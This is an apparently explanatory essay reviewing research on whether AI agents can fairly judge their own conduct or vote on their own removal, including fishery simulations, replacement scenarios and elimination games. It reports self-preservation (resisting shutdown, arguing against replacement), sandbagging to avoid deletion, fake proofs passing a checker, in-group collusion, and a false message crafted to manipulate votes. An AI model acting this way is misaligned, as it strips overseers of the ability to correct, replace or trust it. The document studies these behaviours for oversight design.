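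When models judged an agent's conduct in transcripts of agents working together, they excused the agent when playing its part but blamed it when acting as reviewers in 23% to 31% of cases. They did the opposite in only 3% to 10%. The models hadn't done the work in the transcripts, so the assigned role was enough to change their verdict. The transcripts deliberately left the causes ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether the models were too lenient as the agent or too harsh as reviewers.

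Simple instructions don't solve this. According to Li and colleagues, a model told to be objective tends to defend itself, while one told to argue the other side may blame itself without grounds. They instead trained a small model to give the agent's defence, challenge it and then decide on the evidence. On financial questions where the cause of failure was known, it identified the cause 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for the best model that was only prompted. That is a clear improvement, but the trained model still makes too many errors to be the sole judge.

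An agent that seems to be protecting itself may have an innocent reason for blaming others. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents grouped into simulated companies passed material along a chain, and researchers planted a defect somewhere in it. With six companies, agents running on a GPT model traced the defect correctly in 6.1% of cases when it began in their own company and 37.2% when it began in another. Position in the chain explained the difference, because the agent where the defect entered had received it with the incoming material and so reasonably blamed someone earlier.

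Agents may even be less self-serving than people. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs divided credit for gains and blame for losses, and agents favoured themselves less than humans did. However, the agents chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials, so they may simply have been splitting everything evenly. A vote on an agent's own removal also puts its survival at stake, which neither experiment did.

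### Why a copy is not an independent judge

If an agent shouldn't rule on its own case, a group might ask another copy of the same model to do it. This solves part of the problem, because a copy that hasn't taken part in the work has no earlier decision to defend. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the model that had written the patches separated good ones from bad ones almost perfectly when it rated them in a new conversation.

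A copy of the agent has had the same training, so it is likely to misunderstand the same rule or accept the same bad excuse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider or family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore helps only to the extent that it behaves differently from the agent.

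Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations. Adding a second judge with the same error rate but independent mistakes would reduce the share that both miss to 1%, while adding a copy that makes the same mistakes would leave it at 10%. Real copies probably fall between the two, because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. Their agreement alone doesn't show how independent they are. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reasoned separately, because they saw the same material in training, or because they inherited the same way of deciding.

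Researchers also face this problem when they use a model to judge its own output. Ozer and Nti used GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two judges of the cheating reports, some of which it had written. They hid the models' names and counted a finding only if the other judge, Grok 4.7, agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore could not credit itself with honesty on its own, but it could still block a finding that it had misled the user.

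### Checking the work instead

Some systems avoid self-assessment by checking the work directly. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own code to get better at proving theorems. Such an agent could also rewrite the part that reports success, so the scoring program doesn't use the agent's report. It checks each proof again with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The agent can't edit the scoring program, which rejects proofs with gaps.

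A proof checker can't verify that an agent proved the right theorem. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopted the rule "No agent judges its own output" for a system that translates research papers into Lean. One agent writes the formal statements, and another compares them with the original theorems before anyone tries to prove them. The reviewer can object to the statements but can't edit them. The design still relies on an agent's judgement of whether a formal statement means the same as the original, but that agent isn't the one that wrote the statement.

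The checker can also be faulty, as the DeepMind agents showed when they filled a library with fake proofs. For some questions, there is nothing to check. Logs can show that an agent deleted a file, but not always whether it meant to or whether the deletion was a reasonable response to an unclear order. Logs also can't be used to judge how good an essay is or to predict which member a group short of resources will need next month. Self-reports are most useful in these cases, but false reports are also hardest to detect in them.

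### What a self-score does to the result

Suppose a group scores each member from 0 to 10 and sanctions anyone whose mean score is below 4.5. Four peers give an agent 4, 4, 3 and 3, and it gives itself 9. The peers' mean is 14 / 4 = 3.5, which would lead to a sanction. Including the agent's own score raises the mean to 23 / 5 = 4.6, so the agent avoids the sanction. Any self-score of 8.5 or more would have been enough.

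The median, or middle score, is harder to move. The five scores in order are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 9, so the median is 4 and the group imposes the sanction. The agent could give itself 10 or 1,000 without changing that. But its score would have mattered if the peers had given 3, 4, 5 and 5. A high score would then have made the median 5 and a low one would have made it 4, so the agent would have decided whether it was sanctioned.

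Leaving out an agent's score for itself doesn't help if one of its peers is a copy that scores it just as generously. In the table, copies replace the peers that gave a score of 4.

| Scores counted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four peers: 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Four peers and the agent: 4, 4, 3, 3, 9 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Four peers, one of them a copy: 9, 4, 3, 3 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| Four peers, two of them copies: 9, 9, 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |

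With one copy, the mean passes the threshold but the median doesn't, while with two copies both pass. A group that uses the median therefore still has to decide which agents can score. In larger groups, a single self-score is less of a concern than many copies. With 20 peers averaging 3.5, even a self-score of 10 would raise the mean only to about 3.8.

### Testimony without a vote

A group can ignore an agent's verdict on itself and still listen to its account. The agent may be the only one that knows which instruction it followed or what another agent sent it. In the chain experiment, for instance, the agent that received the defect was wrong about where the defect began, but could have told investigators when it arrived. Refusing to hear the agent would discard evidence and make it easier to convict an innocent agent.

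*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for storing agents' explanations of their decisions. It acknowledges that an agent may invent a reason afterwards or write something plausible but empty. Doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, but auditors still rely on them. Investigators can also compare an explanation with what the agent did. If an agent reported ruling out a network fault, for example, they can look for network checks in its log.

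A group should ask for specific facts it can check, such as which file the agent opened and which message it was answering, before asking whether the agent was at fault. It should check confessions as well as denials, because some models admit things too easily. If there is no record, other members can give the agent's account some weight, depending on how reliable that model's reports have been.

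Even without a vote, an articulate agent might still talk its peers into an acquittal it doesn't deserve. But it has to persuade others, who can ask questions and check the answers. An agent with a good defence loses little under this rule, since it can still tell the others every fact it knows. The rule mainly affects an agent whose only support is its own high opinion of its work, because it can no longer save itself by giving that work a 9.

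## How agents vote on their own removal

An agent that votes on its own removal has more at stake than one that scores its own work, because losing the vote takes it out of the group. The most detailed evidence on how agents vote in this position comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Rehm built a simulation called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which five agents share a fishery, write their own laws and can expel one another. When fish run short, the group may need to lose a member to survive, and every agent that could be expelled has a vote.

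### A fishery that can't feed everyone

The fishery comes from an earlier simulation, GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced to test whether agents can share a resource without destroying it. In Rehm's version, a run lasts up to twelve rounds. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven fish a round and must make up any shortfall from its savings. If it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good.

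Rehm created three levels of scarcity by changing the lake's capacity. A full lake can lose half its fish each round and still recover, and the five agents together need 35 fish.

| Level | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Fish needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

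Under duress, the early surplus is just enough to cover the later shortfall if the agents plan ahead. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can eventually feed only four agents, so the group needs either food from elsewhere or fewer members.

After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move savings between agents, spend from a shared treasury or remove an agent from the game. The software first tests each proposal on a copy of the game. If the proposal breaks a basic rule, for example by creating fish out of nothing, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to fix it.

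The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a law would expel Kate at once, the list includes the line "Kate: REMOVED from the game". If it would expel someone only once the fish stock drops below a certain level, and the stock is still above it, the list shows nobody leaving. Every agent votes, including the one the law would expel. A simple majority passes the law, which runs automatically every round until the group repeals it.

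Rehm tested two models from each of four companies. Anthropic's were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's were GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 Mini. Alibaba's were Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and Mistral's were Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4. All five agents in a run used the same model. Each model ran five times in each condition, for 40 runs per condition.

A run counted as a success if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved. Expelled agents didn't count as starving, so a group could succeed by expelling four members and feeding the fifth.

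### Laws that agents write and then reject

Under abundance, letting agents make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. Under duress, the rate was 5% with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, agents succeeded in none of the 40 runs without laws and in one of the 40 with them.

The agents did consider expelling members. More than a fifth of their 2,171 valid proposals across the three levels could have removed someone.

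| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim's name on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

These figures include runs under abundance, where agents are right to reject removal because the lake can feed everyone. But agents were just as reluctant when removal could have saved the group. Under fatal scarcity, they passed 2 of the 118 laws that named a victim, or 1.7%.

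Many of the 118 proposed laws were harsher than the group needed. Ninety-one would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. Some of these may have made sense after overfishing had reduced the stock. Still, agents passed only one of the 27 proposals that would have removed a single agent.

When a law named agents for removal, those agents voted for it 6% of the time, and the agents it spared voted for it only 18% of the time. Self-interest explains why the named agents rarely supported the law, but not why the spared agents rarely did, since each removal leaves more fish for those who stay.

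The clearest sign of self-interest in the live runs is how agents voted on laws they had written. About 98% of removal laws contained no names and instead selected agents by a rule, such as position in a list or time in the group, so an author might learn only from the preview that its own law would remove it. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal laws 66% of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 19% when it named the author. For Qwen 3.5 122B, the figures were 85% and 3%. Seven of the eight models showed a gap in this direction.

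Some of that gap may have another cause. A law that removes four of five agents is more likely to remove its author than a law that removes one, but the author might reject it for being too drastic. Rehm's later experiments avoid this problem by keeping the law the same.

In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent proposed a law that would remove four of the five agents, including itself. The proposal described a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by their time in the group. The law passed by three votes to two, with all three votes in favour coming from agents it removed. The one agent it spared voted against it. This was the only successful run under fatal scarcity with ordinary majority voting. Agents can therefore vote themselves out without a special prompt, as Mira may have done, but they rarely did so here.

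### Reasoning, a dictator and a reserve

Rehm then changed one feature of the fatal-scarcity game at a time. In one condition, the models could reason at length before proposing and voting. In another, a single agent could enact laws without a vote, and the software blocked any law that would remove that agent. In a third, the treasury started with 100 fish.

| Condition | Successful runs | Removal laws passed | Average number of survivors |
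|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority voting | 1 of 40 | 5 of 147 | 0.45 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | 47 of 156 | 0.82 |
| Dictator | 6 of 40 | 32 of 32 | 0.47 |
| Reserve | 11 of 40 | 5 of 49 | 1.40 |

Extended reasoning made agents much more willing to pass removal laws, but barely increased the number they proposed. All eleven successful runs removed at least one agent. The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no removal laws without reasoning, accounted for 29 of the 47 that passed. Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with reasoning, and its runs lasted an average of 2.8 rounds, down from 10.4.

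The reserve worked differently. The lake falls seven fish short each round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so 100 extra fish can cover the gap if the group doesn't overfish. Ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five agents. But the agents still had to pass a law to share out the fish, and five of the eight models never had a successful run.

Extended reasoning and the reserve had the same success rate, but among runs that reached the final round, an average of about two agents remained with extended reasoning and about four with the reserve. The lake could have fed four without any reserve, so the surviving groups with extended reasoning often expelled more members than they had to. A reserve also eases the conflict of interest, because nobody has to leave for the others to eat.

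The dictators enacted every removal law they wrote, but only six of their runs succeeded, and four of those used Qwen 3.5 122B. The improvement over majority voting isn't statistically significant. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than voting groups (3.27 against 3.73), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abolishing the vote. Still, the results suggest that voters' reluctance was only part of the problem.

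Delay may also play a part. All seven runs with a first removal in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six with a first removal in the seventh round or later. The numbers are small, and groups that acted early may have been in better shape anyway.

### Changing the prompt but not the law

In a live run, each vote depends on the discussion, the state of the lake and the particular law. Rehm therefore wrote a single removal law and asked models to vote on it 5,760 times, with no game history. The voter was always called Alex, and the law would remove either Alex or a peer called Blair. Rehm varied scarcity, whether the model used extended reasoning, and a note at the start of the prompt.

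With no note, agents approved Blair's removal on 50% of ballots and their own on 15%. Scarcity raised the share of ballots on which they approved their own removal from 4% under abundance to 8% under duress and 34% under fatal scarcity.

The table shows how often agents approved the law with some of the notes. The first two columns of results average over all levels of scarcity.

| Note | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Removing oneself under fatal scarcity |
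|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The removed agent finds other work | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive long | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Self-interest, and the removed agent finds other work | 62.1% | 12.5% | 31.2% |

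Under fatal scarcity, agents' acceptance of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the note. Each of the two notes is four sentences long and comes close to telling the agent how to vote, though Rehm attributes the range to a single sentence of framing. The note on duty treats willingness to expel members for the group's survival as a virtue and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded". The note on self-interest tells the agent to be sceptical of proposals to remove it. Rehm acknowledges that the duty note combines several kinds of encouragement, so its effect is an upper limit on what framing can do.

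The note on duty raised agents' acceptance of their own removal by 36 points but their approval of a peer's removal by only 6, so it didn't simply make them more willing to approve everything. Agents told to look after themselves also considered the consequences of removal. Under fatal scarcity, they accepted their own removal 31% of the time when Rehm assured them they would find other work, and 2.5% of the time when he didn't.

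The due-process note lowered approval of a peer's removal by 28 points, while a warning that the peer would not survive lowered it by only 10. Rehm finds this difference surprising, but only the due-process note made the proposed law illegal. It required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning before a group could remove an agent, and nobody had accused Blair of anything. The warning about death gave agents a reason to vote no but left them free to vote yes. Perhaps more surprisingly, agents approved the removal on 22.5% of ballots even with the due-process note.

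If agents did follow such a rule strictly, it would stop a starving group from removing anyone who had behaved well.

Agents also reported on the ballot whether they saw any moral cost in the law. Whichever note the ballot included, they saw one more than 90% of the time, even with the notes where they voted overwhelmingly yes. A group therefore can't rely on moral concern to stop a bad removal, even when every voter expresses it.

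False information can also change the outcome of a vote. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when resources were abundant. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake faced fatal scarcity, that the agent facing removal had consented and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. Rehm tried this attack on only one model, but it suggests that whoever supplies the facts on a ballot may be able to determine the result.

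### Naming the victim and delaying the removal

Agents voting in live runs had been more willing to pass removal laws that didn't take effect immediately. To test this directly, Rehm took a law that Mistral Small 4 agents had passed in a live run. The law limits everyone's catch in an emergency and then removes any agent that can't meet its own needs.

Rehm varied the stock level that counts as an emergency. When the level was high, the law removed an agent immediately and the ballot named that agent. When it was low, the law had no immediate effect and the ballot listed none. Agents approved the immediate version 8.3% of the time and the deferred version 54.7%. Rehm also wrote harmless versions that raised the same agent's catch limit instead of removing it, and agents approved the immediate one 60.1% of the time and the deferred one 63%. Removal therefore lowered support by about 52 points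 when it was immediate, but only 8 when it was deferred.

Voters knew that the deferred law could remove someone. The summary said so, and about two-thirds of those who read it mentioned removal in their reasons. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead, 80% mentioned it. Approval fell to 4.2% for the immediate law and 35.4% for the deferred one, but the gap remained.

The votes behind the 8.3% and 54.7% figures differ in both when the removal happens and whether the ballot names the agent at risk. Rehm separated these two factors in a follow-up that tested an immediate removal listing only "1 agent" and a deferred removal naming the agent at risk.

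| Timing and wording | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no name | 16.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Immediate, with a name | 14.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Deferred, no name | 56.1% | 53.8% | 55.0% |
| Deferred, with a name | 50.6% | 15.3% | 33.0% |

Delay had the larger effect, raising approval by 40 points when the ballot gave no name and by 24 when it did. Giving a name made little difference to votes on a peer, but it cut approval of the voter's own delayed removal from 53.8% to 15.3%.

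Naming a peer lowered approval of a deferred removal by 20 to 33 points in three models and raised it by 33 points in Mistral Small 4. When Rehm treated each model as a single observation, none of the effects of naming or timing remained statistically significant after correction, so it is unclear how well they would hold for other models.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than agents' ethical beliefs. This conclusion is too strong for delay, because immediate and deferred removal are different choices. In the live runs, a member was later removed in 24 of 66 cases after a deferred law passed, compared with 28 of 31 after a law that named its victim. A voter can reasonably oppose expelling someone today but support it if the crisis gets worse.

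The effect of adding the voter's own name is harder to defend. The law and its timing stayed the same, and a careful voter could already have worked out from the ballot which agent was falling short. If the law was fair to any agent it applied to, it was still fair when that agent was Alex.

### Bias towards staying in place

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same kind of inconsistency without a group or a vote. They told a model that a company was considering replacing one AI system with another, and gave it the two systems' test scores. The new system scored up to five percentage points higher on average. The model answered once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement.

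A small improvement may not justify the cost of switching, so either answer could be reasonable. Giving different answers in the two roles is not, because the scores haven't changed. Migliarini and colleagues therefore measured the self-preservation rate:

rate = scenarios where the model keeps itself when current and favours itself when new / all scenarios

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The highest was 77.7%, for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would score 25%, so the lower rates don't all show a clear bias. But a random model would also argue against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and the most biased models almost never did that.

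Models often defended their position by citing drawbacks that were not in the prompt. One acknowledged in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then planned to bring up "stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention". The bias was greatest when the improvement was small. Six models still showed it, at rates from 31% to 78%, when the current system was a known security risk.

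The distortion in the models' answers came mainly from the model that stood to lose its place. When Migliarini and colleagues asked the same models to judge as outsiders, the answers matched those given as the new system more closely than those given as the current one. The models may have been acting a part, since the researchers assigned the roles and some prompts told the model to speak as the system described. A model playing an incumbent might then defend its job as an actor would. But if both roles had brought out equal amounts of advocacy, neither should have been much closer to the impartial view.

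These results broadly agree with Rehm's. In both studies, models judged the same facts differently when their own position was at stake, and reasoning usually reduced the difference. The self-preservation rate was 76.6% for a standard version of Qwen3-30B and 33.2% for a version trained to reason. On Rehm's ballots about the voter's own removal, reasoning changed 155 votes from no to yes and 44 from yes to no.

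The studies seem to disagree about Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had the lowest self-preservation rate in one, but in the other it never accepted its own removal on the fixed ballots without a note. The second result may reflect a dislike of expulsion more than a wish to stay, because on the replayed law it also rejected every ballot that named a peer. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker systems, so its low self-preservation rate may come from deferring to any challenger without weighing the evidence, which would also make it a poor judge of its own removal.

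### Self-interest and instructions

Agents might vote to stay because they favour themselves, or because they think their instructions require it. Research on shutdown shows that the two can look alike. Experiments had found that some models resisted being switched off before they finished a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a mistaken belief that finishing the task took priority. The resistance disappeared when the prompt gave priority to allowing the shutdown.

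Clear instructions don't always stop models from favouring themselves. Migliarini and colleagues told models to accept replacement willingly if a better system appeared. The share of scenarios in which the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B favoured itself fell to 3.2%, but the standard version still did so in 32.1%.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as tool-using agents that could act on a decision about themselves, such as whether to shut down or hand work to a replacement. In 26.4% of episodes, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome that the people they worked for needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

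Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be harmed, to find out what the agents were protecting. Agents deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in 5% when the score had no such consequence, which is good evidence of self-preservation. In another pair, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes normally, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An agent that votes against its own removal may likewise be trying to protect work that others depend on, and the group should ask about this before assuming that it is only protecting itself.

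The size of the penalty also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, agents blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Rehm's agents faced only complete removal, so their votes may overstate how strongly agents would resist a lighter sanction.

In Rehm's experiments, self-interest looks like a default that instructions can override. Without a note, the fixed ballot didn't tell Alex to value its own place, but agents were still more than three times as likely to approve Blair's removal as their own. The notes moved their votes almost all the way in either direction. The default could come from training, or from models imitating how characters usually behave in survival stories, but these experiments can't show which.

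An agent's vote on its own removal is weak evidence about whether the removal is justified, because a vote against it may reflect the agent's stake and a vote for it may reflect the prompt. The prompt's influence is easier to overlook, since a vote for one's own removal looks like consent. If whoever writes the prompt can raise acceptance from 34% to 91%, they bear much of the responsibility for the result.

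### Larger groups, misconduct and secret ballots

Rehm tested only groups of five. In a group that small, a law that removes three members can't get a majority unless at least one of the three votes for it. In a group of fifty, three agents would rarely decide the result. The survivors would also gain less from each removal, so they might have less reason to expel anyone. A different voting threshold could change the results as well.

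The fishery also tests only removal for lack of resources. In a misconduct case, voters would have to weigh evidence as well, and they might be angry with the subject agent or afraid of it. The due-process note suggests that agents take the absence of an offence seriously, but Rehm did not test how they vote when there is strong evidence of one.

Agents voted publicly, and Rehm did not compare this with a secret ballot. In a small pilot with four models, threats, rewards for silence and protection for dissenters had no clear effect on how agents voted. But agents sometimes reported a moral concern privately and used no moral language in the reason they gave other agents. Under fatal scarcity, extended reasoning raised the share of such responses by about 19 percentage points. A secret ballot might therefore change what agents tell one another even if it doesn't change their votes.

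Rehm used the same model for every agent in a run, so the results can't show whether agents would rather expel a member that runs on a different model. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups of 9 to 25 agents voted on which peer to exclude. When agents could see labels for one another's model families, they split into factions by label, even when the labels were false.

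## Loyalty and rivalry in votes on other agents

A group can bar the subject agent from voting on its own removal, but the agent's allies and rivals would still have a stake in the result. Suppose a group of eight decides by simple majority, and the subject agent has three allies who will vote to keep it and four rivals who will vote to remove it, whatever the evidence. If the agent votes, the result is a 4–4 tie and it stays. If it can't vote, its rivals remove it by four votes to three.

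A voter is partial if it would judge the same conduct differently had another agent done it. An agent may also vote against a rival because its prompt cast it as a competitor, or because it is imitating stories and game shows in its training data where contestants form alliances and vote one another out. The agent being voted on loses its place in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, a new prompt might stop an agent from acting as a competitor but not from favouring its friends.

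### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues, reports that some of the most capable models resist the shutdown of another model. An agent with this tendency might vote to keep a peer regardless of the evidence.

A model may resist a peer's shutdown for reasons other than loyalty. It may need the peer to finish its task, or it may object to any irreversible deletion. In the *SurvAIval* experiments, agents resisted their own deletion far more often when their memory held a clinic's only notes, and they might protect a peer for a similar reason. To isolate loyalty, researchers could test whether a model resists the shutdown of a peer more than that of an ordinary program that does the same job. They could also test whether it resists more for a familiar peer than for a stranger.

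Training can create an attachment to a model family. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to identify with their whole model series. When asked what to carry over, the trained versions chose to keep their series in 78% to 99% of responses, depending on the model, and ranked it first in 30% to 93%. The base models kept it in 1% to 70% of responses and ranked it first in 0% to 40%. Both versions saw the same wording, so the training explains the difference. But some base models usually kept the series too, so a vote to keep a related model isn't always a sign of attachment.

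### When a group label matters

Agents can also favour their own group when the groups are meaningless. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, split eight agents at a time into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents one-off decisions that differed in a single respect, such as whether they could see the group labels or the record of earlier rounds. The study measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own side minus the points it gave the other. It covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

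When agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, a group label alone produced strong favouritism. When they could keep points, and so had to give some up to favour anyone, the label's median effect fell from about six points to about two in the twelve models that had shown a clear effect. Chen suggests that a model is drawn to act out its group membership when it gives up nothing by doing so. Part of the fall occurs simply because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally. Still, in many earlier experiments on group bias in language models, the models had nothing to give up, so the results probably overstate how much a label alone would sway a vote in which the voter does.

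Agents were influenced more by what they had seen their group do. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, ten rounds of history added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, which also extended to strangers with the same label. Chen then replaced the real history with scripted ones. Favouritism almost disappeared when everyone in the script had shared equally. In all 15 models, if the agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent did too.

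This is the best control in any of these studies, because the task stays the same and only the observed behaviour changes. Imitation of human tribalism can't easily explain why agents would favour the opposing group. The agents seem to have been following whatever pattern they had seen, so a group's first few removal votes could influence many later ones. If members see allies acquit one another, they may learn to do the same.

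An agent that behaves fairly in a fair group may still favour its own side in a partisan one. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when agents created their own history, but it favoured its own side by 5.6 points after a script in which each group looked after itself. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group, but favoured its own side by only 0.8 points after the same partisan script.

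An individual's record can override the group's. Chen scripted a history in which one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and one outsider had been generous. With group labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own member. When the labels were visible, GPT-4o went from favouring the outsider by 1.3 points to favouring its own member by 1.4. A voter may therefore side with an ally it knows has behaved badly when the ballot draws attention to the group.

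### Betrayal, reprimand and excuses

Chen also tested how agents react when their own group mistreats them. In this script, two named members targeted the agent for five rounds while the others went along. Every OpenAI model then reported identifying less with its group, and 12 of the 15 also gave much less to members who had taken no part.

Next, either the offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. By round 30, GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its own group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after the return of the points, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 when nothing had happened.

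A group may therefore be able to win back a victim's trust without removing the offender. However, the reprimand restored favouritism in Terra, so a reconciled victim may be a less impartial judge of outsiders. On the stronger models, the victim also still gave the offenders about zero points after every kind of repair, which makes it a poor choice of voter if they later face removal.

Agents can be lenient towards an offender from their own group. When a member of their own group cheated in a tournament, o3 and several of the smaller or older models gave it between 1 and 4.3 points more than they gave an outsider who had done the same thing. This is close to a direct test of partiality, since only the cheater's group changed. However, the agents were dividing points, and they might behave differently if they had to decide whether to remove the cheater.

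The group's reaction also influenced whether agents punished the cheat. Almost all agents chose to give up a point to disown it publicly, but when the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share that did so fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. An agent with no particular loyalty to the accused may therefore acquit it because other members already have.

### Factions in a removal vote

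Del Giudice and colleagues tested the effect of labels in an actual removal vote. In each round, every agent names a peer to remove, and the peer leaves if about two-thirds of the group agree. The whole group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time, so no agent gains by surviving.

The researchers identified factions by grouping agents that adopted one another's votes. They then scored how closely these groups matched the model families, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Scores were between 0.02 and 0.08 when agents saw no labels and between 0.55 and 0.76 when they saw true family labels. Arbitrary colour labels produced scores at least as high as family names did, up to 0.95.

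Agents that share a model therefore don't automatically form a bloc. They may not even know that they share a model. Without a label, the models named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers, and when given a false label, they repeated it in 78%.

The scores show that agents voted together, but not that they spared their own side. The rules may also have encouraged blocs by accident. The target size equalled the size of the smallest family, so in a group with three families of three, keeping one family and removing the other two was an obvious plan. Weaker factions also appeared when agents elected a leader, where the rules didn't make such a plan obvious, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. The labels didn't help the agents coordinate. In groups of 12, the success rate in the removal game fell from 82.5% without labels to 50% with them.

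AI agents may favor models from their own company even when names are hidden. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 elimination games inspired by the television show *Survivor*, each with seven players under anonymous names. Each round, players talk privately, make speeches and vote one player out. The eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. After allowing for how popular each company's models were, Murphy found that voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own company. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and 3.7 for Anthropic's, which was not statistically significant.

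These voters couldn't see who had made the finalists, so they may have preferred a familiar way of arguing or playing. Better controls greatly reduced a similar preference in models that judge their own writing. A useful control here would be to have an unrelated model rewrite every speech in the same style and then repeat the vote.

### Whose word voters believe

Group membership can affect what voters believe as well as how they vote. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with known answers and showed them seven peers who all chose the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when there were no groups, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

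The researchers then added one peer who gave the right answer. When this peer came from the other group and the mistaken majority came from the model's own, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time. The correct answer made the model more likely to follow the majority because it came from the other group. In a removal case, if a rival tells the truth about the subject agent, that agent's allies might likewise become more convinced of its innocence.

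Because the questions had right answers and the wrong answer stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the group label. The models weren't competing for anything, so an elimination game can't explain the effect. The differences are modest, however, and asking the models to reason before answering removed most of them. With reasoning, the models followed their own group's mistake 8.1% of the time and the other group's 5.6% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from the 6.7% without groups.

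### Agents under threat of elimination

Rivalry gives an agent a reason to make others look worse, as competitors did with false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary debates among four leading models with debates whose prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner, where the loser "will be removed from the platform".

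Another model scored the agents from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration and attacks on opponents. In persuasive essays, the average of the four scores rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with a definite answer, the average score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Agents under threat may therefore argue more honestly when others can check what they say.

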